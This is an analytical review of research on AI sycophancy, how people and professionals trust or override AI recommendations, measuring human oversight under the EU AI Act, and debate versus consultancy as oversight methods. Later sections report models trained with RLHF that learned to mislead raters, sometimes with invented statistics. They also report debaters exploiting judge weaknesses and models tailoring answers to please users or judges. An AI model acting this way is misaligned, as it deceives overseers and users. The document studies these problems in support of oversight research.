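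Some developers use an AI judge with written criteria in place of human raters, and these criteria can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for 20 positive values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage inappropriate agreement. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria, and trained others on criteria that favoured the opposite value. Models trained on the positive values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. Twenty randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions, so inappropriate agreement depends on how developers define each value.

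### How often recent models give way

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models on 3,298 messages designed to invite sycophancy. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. The newest models tested, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors.

The models gave way most often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, at an average rate of 34%, compared with 14% for the most open users. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the overall rate by 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, including by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference. These figures come from invented users and deliberately difficult messages, so they do not measure how often the models give way in ordinary use.

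A standard accuracy test can miss an AI system's tendency to follow the user's opinion. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with four different sets of instructions, first on general knowledge questions that contained no user opinion, then on different questions where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

| Instructions | Accuracy, no opinion shown | Accuracy under pressure |
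|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53% | 82% |
| None (default) | 54% | 60% |
| Be supportive, disagree gently | 54% | 45% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 54% | 9% |

The two columns use different questions, so only differences within a column are meaningful. The first test could not distinguish a version whose answers usually stayed correct from one whose answers nearly always became wrong. Telling users a model's accuracy, which worked well in Lu and Yin's experiment, will therefore mislead those who state their opinions if the accuracy was measured on questions without opinions.

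### Experiments in which agreement raised trust

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people received AI responses about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all four writers to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI response that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

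People whose AI took their side felt more in the right (by 2.0 points out of 7 in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second) and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI's competence more, by 0.47 and 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 7, and said they were more likely to use it again. They called the AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other group. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

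If the forum's verdicts were right, people in the first experiment put more trust in the AI that was wrong, so accuracy can't explain their trust. In the second experiment, the researchers chose the AI's verdict before it received any information about the conflict, so neither version's verdict depended on the facts.

The comparison AI also told people that they had behaved badly, so part of the difference in trust may come from people resenting criticism rather than liking agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a study of how sycophancy affects people's other relationships, uses a better comparison for separating these two explanations. It compares an agreeing AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and both have the same instructions on tone.

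Naveed and Fain had 200 real users discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Trust averaged 3.73 out of 5 for the version that put accuracy first and 4.26 for the default. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They became less confident in their opinion after 14% of conversations with it, compared with 4% for the default.

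The two versions with sycophantic instructions did not get significantly better ratings than the default version, possibly because the default was already agreeable. When given a user's opinion on questions about AI research, the default version gave the matching answer 72% of the time, while a neutral model would do so about half the time.

This experiment did not hold accuracy fixed either. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions, but the policy questions had no correct answer. Their instructions also changed the AI's tone, not just how often it agreed, so users may have disliked the tone in which the accuracy-first version disagreed with them.

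Sycophancy may also make people surer of themselves. Naveed and Fain cite work by Rathje and colleagues, who found that political conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Political opinions usually have no agreed right answer, so researchers cannot hold accuracy fixed, and greater certainty alone does not prove overconfidence. But people would become overconfident if they treated an AI's copy of their opinion as independent support, like the participant who becomes 90% sure but is still right 70% of the time.

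### Experiments in which obvious sycophancy lowered trust

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found the opposite effect on factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. The 100 participants answered three questions. Half were given ordinary ChatGPT, and half were given a version designed to agree with whatever they said. They had to consult the AI on the first question but not on the other two. In the ordinary group, 94% consulted it and followed its answer all three times, compared with 58% in the sycophantic group.

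Accuracy differed here too, because the sycophantic version was right only when the participant was. Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question. In the sycophantic group, ratings of trust fell significantly among those who learned the answers (p = .002) but not among the others (p = .26). This suggests that discovering mistakes reduced trust, though the difference between those two results may be due to chance.

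Carro argues that people distrusted the agreement itself. Sixteen participants who never learned the answers followed the sycophantic version every time, yet 15 of them said its responses were unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them. However, participants "follow" an AI that repeats their answer just by keeping that answer, so the 58% measures final agreement and not reliance.

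The sycophancy was also very obvious. Participants had to prompt the model to consider their beliefs, and many attributed its behaviour to that prompt or to the custom version. Carro excluded 70 other people because they hadn't followed instructions or because the sycophantic version had stopped agreeing, so the results come from people who saw it work as planned.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and flattery separately. Their 224 participants discussed self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o that either adopted their view or kept presenting both sides, and either praised them or used a neutral tone. The table shows how authentic participants found each version, on a scale from 1 to 7.

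| | Adopts the user's view | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the AI seem less authentic when it came with praise and more authentic when the tone was neutral (p = .033 for the difference between the two effects). People who found the AI more authentic also trusted it more, and Sun and Wang infer that neutral agreement raises trust and flattering agreement lowers it. This inference is indirect because participants rated authenticity and trust in the same survey, so either could have influenced the other. Participants also barely noticed the praise, rating the flattering versions 4.97 out of 7 for warmth and compliments and the neutral ones 4.81. Accuracy played no part because the topic had no correct answer.

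The two studies fit the idea that sycophancy raises trust until people recognise it. If so, making an AI less gushing without making it more honest could increase unwarranted trust. But no experiment here varied only how noticeable the sycophancy was, and Carro's participants also wanted help with factual questions.

None of these experiments compared equally accurate systems that differed in how often they agreed with the user. The two-choice task makes this comparison simple. If a participant is right on 70% of cases, an AI that copies their answers is also right on 70% and agrees with them on every case, while an independent AI with the same accuracy agrees on 58%. If participants trusted the copying AI more, the agreement would have to be the reason.

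### Agreeing with a decision and agreeing with its reasons

Park and colleagues' study of everyday dilemmas is evidence that people do not simply prefer advisers that agree with them. Participants chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the option those values did not favour 40% of the time. They chose the adviser that shared their values and recommended the favoured option 31% of the time (p = .006 for the difference from 40%), and the one that only recommended the favoured option 29% of the time.

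When an adviser recommended the favoured option, sharing participants' values made no detectable difference (p = .54). Park and colleagues suggest that people wanted to consider an alternative if someone argued for it in terms they cared about.

The mix of advisers may explain part of this result. In every dilemma, two advisers recommended the favoured option and one recommended the other. Participants who leaned towards the other option had one adviser to choose, while the rest split their choices between two. Together, those two advisers received 60% of choices, compared with the 67% expected by chance. That is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for agreement, but it does not show that people prefer disagreement. Because the favoured option came from a questionnaire, some participants may also have agreed with the adviser that supposedly opposed them.

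Agreement mattered more when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates. Between the two advisers that shared their values, preference shifted 13 points towards the one that also recommended the option they favoured (p = .001). Participants also became more likely to reject all three advisers, doing so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about whom to let draft a message, and 38% of choices about whom to let act for them. An adviser that acts for someone may carry out a recommendation that the person could have ignored if they had only consulted it. Greater autonomy may not be the only reason for the change, because the new tasks also differed from the original dilemmas in other ways and participants had to choose without seeing how the advisers would handle them.

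## Professionals who approve or override AI recommendations

When an AI system recommends a diagnosis or a dismissal, a professional often has to approve the recommendation before it takes effect. This review is meant to catch the system's mistakes, but it catches only those the reviewer recognizes, and the approval rate does not show how many that is.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a reviewer is right on 70% of cases and approves the AI's answer whenever it matches their own judgment. The AI is right on 60% of cases, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. In 100 cases, both are right on 42 and both are wrong on 12, so the reviewer approves 54 answers, of which 42 (78%) are correct. The reviewer stops 28 of the AI's 40 mistakes and approves the other 12.

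A second AI is also right on 60 cases but agrees with the reviewer on 80. The AI and the reviewer are both right on 55 cases and both wrong on 25. Only 69% of the approvals are correct, and the reviewer stops only 15 of the AI's 40 mistakes. A manager who watched the approval rate would see it rise from 54% to 80% and could easily conclude that the second AI was better.

| AI and reviewer | Answers approved | Approvals that are correct | AI mistakes stopped | Correct answers rejected |
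|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate, independent mistakes | 54 | 78% | 28 of 40 | 18 of 60 |
| 60% accurate, shared mistakes | 80 | 69% | 15 of 40 | 5 of 60 |
| 60% accurate, independent mistakes, reviewer gives way on a random half of disagreements | 77 | 66% | 14 of 40 | 9 of 60 |
| 80% accurate, independent mistakes | 62 | 90% | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 |

The approval rate rises if the AI becomes more accurate, if it shares more of the reviewer's mistakes, or if the reviewer becomes more compliant. In these examples, it rises least when the AI becomes more accurate.

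The benefit of review also depends on what happens to rejected answers. In a two-choice task, if the reviewer always replaces AI answers they disagree with, the final answer is always the reviewer's. It is right 70% of the time with every AI in the table, so the AI does not improve accuracy. The AI can help if someone looks again at the disputed cases. If a specialist settled all of them correctly, final accuracy would be 88% with the first AI and 75% with the second. The remaining errors would be cases that the reviewer and the AI both got wrong, which never reach the specialist.

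### Police officers, psychologists and civil servants

Professionals tend to place more trust in AI recommendations that match their own view. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. Officers chose between two places to intercept the offenders, and a mock AI recommended one of the places. The researchers had learned from interviews which place most officers would favour. In the robbery, for example, it was the one near the motorway, because such offenders usually escape in fast cars.

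Across 294 responses, officers trusted a recommendation 0.38 points more on a seven-point scale when it matched professional judgment (p = .003). Explaining the recommendation made no detectable difference (p = .33). Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended place (p = .045).

Selten and colleagues write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought, but their figures show a milder preference. Recommendations that went against the officers' professional judgment scored 4.73 for trust without an explanation and 4.98 with one, both above the scale's midpoint of 4.

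The researchers describe the preference as confirmation bias, but they varied only whether the recommendation matched professional judgment and whether it came with an explanation. Neither place was the right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether officers trusted good recommendations more than bad ones. It also cannot show that their preference was a mistake, because a competent officer's agreement with a recommendation is some evidence that it is right. To demonstrate bias, researchers would have to show that the difference in trust was larger than the officers' accuracy justified.

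The officers also gave no answer before seeing the recommendation, so "following" it means that their final choice matched it. The researchers included a group that saw no recommendation, but left it out of the analysis. Its choices could have shown how many officers would have picked the recommended place anyway.

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students received assessments and triage recommendations from a mock AI. They were more inclined to trust and accept recommendations that matched their own initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted them. Accepting a matching recommendation requires no change of mind, so some of the higher acceptance would be expected even without confirmation bias. Scepticism from people who claim expertise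 is also reasonable if they really have it.

Clinicians cite a model's agreement with their own judgment as a reason to trust it. One participant in the qualitative study *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* saw no reason to distrust the model because "Everything fits with my own clinical judgment from what I've seen".

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, studied whether people follow advice that matches a stereotype, rather than advice that matches their own judgment. Participants acted as members of a Dutch school board and chose which of three teachers would lose their job. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The score came from either an algorithm or human consultants, and participants were told it was 95% accurate.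 The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. About nine in ten did not choose the teacher with the lowest score.

In the second experiment, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or a common Moroccan one. The 792 participants were members of the public, who can serve on such boards. They dismissed this teacher 12.3% of the time if the name was Moroccan and 8.6% if it was Dutch. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning people follow advice more when it fits a stereotype. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = .042 in a one-tailed test, .083 in a two-tailed one). Most of the difference came from participants who thought the score was from human consultants (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought it was from the algorithm, the rates were 11.6% and 10.6%, but this contrast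 between the two sources could be due to chance (p = .15).

The third experiment found the reverse among 1,203 civil servants, who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher 5.0% of the time when the name was Moroccan and 8.3% when it was Dutch (p = .02). They also followed the algorithm's advice less often than the consultants' advice. A few weeks earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, guided by an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families, many from ethnic minorities, of benefits fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to appear fair, since the survey came through a panel with links to the government.

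Only the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan name, so the result has two possible explanations. Participants may have believed the score more when it fitted a stereotype, or they may have been readier to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever the score. The researchers could have separated these explanations by sometimes giving the Moroccan name to a high-scoring teacher, or by showing some participants no scores.

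### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of radiologists and an AI against a standard set by a panel of five specialists. The 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without the AI's estimates and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

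Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates moved their own towards them, reducing the average gap by 18%, but did not become more accurate overall. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved radiologists' accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved accuracy slightly.

The researchers attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own information, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The first error cannot explain the harm, because someone who moves only part of the way towards a better estimate changes fewer decisions than they should, but each change is in the right direction.

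People who treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own can revise theirs in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI puts the probability at 30%. Taken alone, that estimate is evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who has noticed the same faint shadow may already have put the probability at 50%, and the AI's 30% may then be a reason to lower it. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence will raise theirs. When the AI's estimates were between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised theirs, although correct updating would have lowered them.

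The reviewer in the opening example could make the same error with the AI that agrees on 80 cases. Assuming independent mistakes, the reviewer would expect to be right 78% of the time when the two agree, but is right only 69% of the time. When they disagree, the reviewer would expect to be right 61% of the time, but is right on 15 of 20 cases, or 75%. The reviewer would therefore be too confident after agreement and too ready to give way after disagreement.

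Agarwal and colleagues infer from how radiologists changed their estimates that they treated their own information and the AI's as independent. They compared three models of how radiologists might combine the two sources, and the one that assumed independence fitted far better (3.3 on a measure where lower is better, against 32.2 and 29.3). In this model, AI evidence that should multiply the odds of a condition by 10 multiplies them by only about 1.8. They also checked whether radiologists were reluctant to rule anything out, perhaps for fear of being sued, but this did not fit the data, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

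Some caution is warranted because the comparison used only the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both with and without the AI, and the researchers had not registered the models in advance. The best model also predicts much smaller effects than the researchers observed. In the cases where it predicts that the AI will help, the radiologists' average error fell by 0.095, but the predicted fall was only 0.018. The data are good evidence that radiologists behaved roughly as if the two sources were independent, but they do not show whether radiologists believed this, and the researchers take no position on it.

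Other professionals have given an AI too much weight. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms from 40 cases with AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Even the very experienced readers overrode fewer than half of the AI's mistakes, though they would probably have rated most of those cases correctly without it.

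*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. They also rejected about one in six correct recommendations. The police and psychology studies are therefore not enough to conclude that professionals reliably resist bad advice.

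### Child welfare workers and other evidence from practice

Most of this research comes from surveys and simulations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians, only two of which took place in real clinical settings. Eighteen of the 45 measured what clinicians did with the advice. The most common measure, used in eight of them, was agreement between the clinician and the AI, which can be high even if the advice doesn't change the clinician's decisions.

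In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of real meetings in which American caseworkers discussed whether the government should intervene in a family. The caseworkers ignored middling risk scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained the difference by saying the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors, or lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to fit the score, though the researchers found no principled opposition to algorithms.

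The caseworkers' explanations may often have been correct. Agarwal and colleagues found that clinical history the AI lacked made radiologists more accurate. But the algorithm lacks the same context when its score agrees with the caseworkers' judgment. If they raise this objection only when they disagree with the score, they will never use it to question a mistake they share with the algorithm. To find out whether they were right to disregard the scores, researchers would need to know what later happened to the families, and those outcomes are hard to interpret when an intervention may have changed them.

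### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output.

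These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to Data Protection Report (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI within regulated products. The list includes systems that evaluate employees, such as the one that scores teachers in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment.

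The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write technical standards. Providers that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards' guidance on measuring oversight will matter a great deal. Article 14 itself sets no minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. It mentions the risk that reviewers will defer too much, but not the risk that they will make the same mistakes as the system.

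### Override rates as evidence of oversight

An override rate is poor evidence that staff reject the right AI answers, though an organisation could report it to try to demonstrate effective oversight. An override does prove that staff can reject an answer, which is part of what Article 14 requires.

If an AI gets 60 of 100 answers right, two reviewers can each override 20 answers and stop different numbers of mistakes. A reviewer who shares many of the AI's mistakes stops 15, while one who overrides at random stops 8. A third reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, overrides 46 answers and stops 28 mistakes, but wrongly rejects 18 correct answers. None of these override rates is a sensible target, because the best rate depends on how often the AI is right and would be zero if it were always right.

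Reviewers could also meet a target for overrides without improving their oversight, by rejecting a few more answers at random. A high override rate can also mean that staff pay little attention to the AI, as the caseworkers often did.

Separate override rates for the AI's mistakes and its correct answers would be much more informative.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Mistakes overridden | Correct answers overridden |
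|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 46% | 70% | 30% |
| Shared mistakes | 20% | 38% | 8% |
| Overrides at random | 20% | 20% | 20% |

To calculate these figures, an organisation has to find out the correct answer for at least a sample of cases, including approved ones.

### Remedies for review work and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to warn reviewers, but they cannot tell from a warning which of their agreements with the AI are shared mistakes. Health Education England already warns clinicians against accepting AI output uncritically because it fits their intuition, and against rejecting it without due consideration because it does not.

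If reviewers record their own judgment before the AI's advice appears, the organisation can see when the AI changed a decision and when the reviewer already agreed. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether answering first makes people more or less likely to follow wrong advice, so the main benefit is better measurement. The main drawback is the extra time. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues took 2.8 minutes per patient, and slightly longer when they saw the AI's estimates. A complete extra reading of every case would add almost five hours per 100 patients. Doing the extra reading for only a random tenth of cases would add 28 minutes and still give a reasonable estimate of how often reviewers and the AI agree.

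If reviewers' judgments are recorded, software could combine them with the AI's, a step at which many reviewers fail. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best combination of radiologist and AI would score 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They warn that radiologists who knew their estimates would be combined this way might change what they report to influence the result.

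An organisation can mix deliberately wrong AI answers into the normal workload and count how many the reviewers catch, much as Dratsch and colleagues did in their experiment. Someone must remove any that get through before they affect a patient or a claimant. If a reviewer catches about 70%, it takes about 80 planted errors to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. At one planted error for every 50 real cases, the reviewer would have to work through 4,000 real cases to encounter that many.

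The planted errors must also resemble the AI's own. If the organisation reverses the correct answer on randomly chosen cases, a reviewer with 70% accuracy will stop 70% of these planted errors, even if the reviewer makes so many of the same mistakes as the AI that they stop only 38% of its real errors. Reusing the AI's past mistakes is better, but the organisation only knows about the ones somebody noticed, which may be the easiest to catch.

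Scoring reviewers only on their disagreements with the AI saves work because the organisation needs correct answers only for the disputed cases. But used alone, this score rewards the wrong reviewers. The reviewer who shares the AI's mistakes is right in 15 of 20 disagreements, or 75%. The reviewer with independent mistakes is right in 28 of 46, or 61%, but stops almost twice as many errors. Reviewers who know about the scoring may also approve more answers to avoid being scored.

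Also checking a random sample of approvals would correct this, because 31% of the first reviewer's approvals are wrong, compared with only 22% of the second's. Such checks can be expensive when the correct answer is hard to establish. Agarwal and colleagues needed five specialists to assess each X-ray, and this still gave them an expert consensus rather than a confirmed diagnosis.

**Choosing reviewers whose errors differ from the system's.** The most accurate reviewer may not catch the most AI mistakes. Suppose the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases. Reviewer A is right on 80, but 16 of A's 20 mistakes are on cases the AI also gets wrong. Reviewer B is right on only 70, but B's mistakes are independent of the AI's. Of the AI's 40 mistakes, A would catch 24 and B about 28.

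| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency with the AI | 0.36 | 0 |
| AI mistakes stopped | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Correct answers rejected | 4 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Final accuracy if the reviewer's answer stands | 80% | 70% |
| Final accuracy if a specialist settles every dispute correctly | 84% | 88% |

Reviewer A is the better choice if the reviewer has the final say. Reviewer B is better if a specialist settles disputes, but the specialist will then have 46 cases to settle instead of 28.

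To choose between reviewers, the organisation must know how each one does on cases the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, finding 80 of its mistakes takes about 1,600 cases with known answers, and every candidate must judge those 80 without seeing the AI's answer. The results may not last, because an update can change which mistakes the AI makes, and reviewers who work with an AI for a long time may begin to make the same mistakes it does.

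## People judging AI answers they cannot check themselves

When an AI system is much more accurate on a subject than the person judging it, that person's agreement is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct, because the person may be guessing or hold a false belief.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific developments that few laypeople follow. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific claims, one consistent with each general statement. Among participants who later read a debate, those with the wrong general belief initially chose the right specific claim only 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent of an AI's, they would agree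 with a 60% accurate AI on 44% of claims and with a 90% accurate one on only 26%. They were also more confident on average than participants whose general belief was right, at 61 out of 100 compared with 55.

### Ratings that reward convincing answers

Developers who train AI systems on human ratings face the same problem, because a rater who cannot check an answer may reward it for sounding right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's output before and after training. In the study, 35 people judged the model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged its programs, with ten minutes for each. The reading questions had two options, and the model argued for the one it chose. The training reward for reading came from a second model that imitated human ratings, and the reward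 for programming came from passing two simple tests, similar to the ones raters write for themselves.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

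Training barely changed how often the answers were correct. An error rate of 59% on two-option questions is worse than tossing a coin.

Raters gave no answer of their own before seeing the model's, so the study cannot show which of them would have made its mistakes anyway. But prior agreement cannot explain why raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues calculated this increase only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, and because each question had two options, its wrong answer was the same both times. The trained model argued for those answers more convincingly, sometimes with invented statistics.

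Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training itself was flawed. In the reading task, the model that gave the reward never saw the passage, and the model in training saw too short an extract to work out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading set-ups with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let both models see the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as its reward rose.

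Wen's team replied that real raters also lack the time to check long texts. That is a fair reason to hide the passage from the rater, but not from the model, which then knows no more than the rater does. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about systems that know more than their raters. The corrected experiment used no human raters, so it cannot show whether people would still have approved more of the new model's mistakes. More recent training experiments have also used AI judges. In one that Carro and colleagues cite, training on debates improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

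### Debate and consultancy

Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and a human judge decides between them, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system defends one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

Early experiments gave the advisers a text that the judges could not see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one by Michael and colleagues (2023), in which judges were less accurate when one adviser argued for an answer (consultancy) than when two argued for opposing answers (debate), often because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the advisers more persuasive. This raised judges' accuracy with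 debate but lowered it with consultancy, because the consultants who gained the most persuasiveness were defending wrong answers.

Debate also holds the agreement rate constant, because one debater always supports the judge's initial answer and the other always opposes it. A judge who sides with whichever debater agrees with them will therefore keep that answer. A consultant, however, may support a judge's mistake with nobody to object.

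But these comparisons put consultancy at a disadvantage, because researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the side it takes is no evidence of the truth. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let an AI defend its own answer to programming and logic problems, with or without a second AI that could agree or object. The judges were weaker AI models. In three of five pairings, adding the critic cut approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and adding it did not help. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate and uses less computation.

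An AI that can choose which side to argue may choose the side the judge favours. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models tended to defend the position that suited a description of the judge, even when they had previously favoured a different one. Experiments that assign the sides cannot detect this tendency.

### Judges who began with the wrong answer

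In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer droplets than surgical ones. Before each session, they recorded an answer and their confidence in it. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds. Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy.

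The sceptics' accuracy rose from 62% to 69% with debate, but this does not show that debate corrects false beliefs, because they began almost as accurate as the mainstream group, which was right 64% of the time. A sceptical outlook poorly predicted who was wrong about a given claim, so testing that requires splitting the results by each judge's initial answer.

Splitting judges by whether they began right or wrong can mislead, because those who began wrong can only improve and those who began right can only get worse. Even people who answered at random the second time would "correct" half of their mistakes. The useful comparison is between how often judges corrected wrong answers and how often they abandoned right ones, or between debate and consultancy. The published percentages from Rahman and colleagues and from Carro and colleagues are detailed enough to recover the counts.

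| | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate did not correct more mistakes than consultancy in either experiment. Its whole advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. Keeping overseers from being argued out of correct answers is valuable, but it is a different benefit from leading mistaken people to the truth. Debate also looked weakest with the judges who most needed correcting. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, debate corrected 33% and consultancy corrected 42%, though this difference could easily be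 due to chance (p = .29).

The consultancy sessions show why mistakes survive. The table gives the share of judges who ended with the right answer.

| | Consultant supported the initial answer | Consultant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge began right | 90% of 135 | 49% of 140 |
| Judge began wrong | 19% of 90 | 75% of 83 |

Among judges who had a wrong answer, 81% kept it when the consultant defended it, compared with 55% of those who heard a debate. Half of the judges who had a correct answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it.

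Debate's 10-point lead depends heavily on assigning the consultant a random side. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions where the consultant was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right 80% of the time, their accuracy would be 75%, which is better than they managed with debate. The two methods would be equal for a consultant that was right about 70% of the time. These estimates are rough, because an AI's own mistakes might be harder to spot than assigned ones, but that lead does not carry over to ordinary use of a good system.

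Carro and colleagues' participants each judged only one claim. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words. Overall accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate (p = .028). Among the 45 participants with the wrong general belief, it rose from 20% to 44%, as 13 people switched to the right answer and 2 switched away from it. The p-value for this second rise is about .007 on its own, but .163 after the researchers' correction for the many tests they ran. The result is fairly good evidence that these people moved towards the truth, though they were still less accurate than if they had guessed at random.

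The debate group had also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. A control group that reconsidered its answers without help would have shown how much of the gain depended on the debate. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving accuracy.

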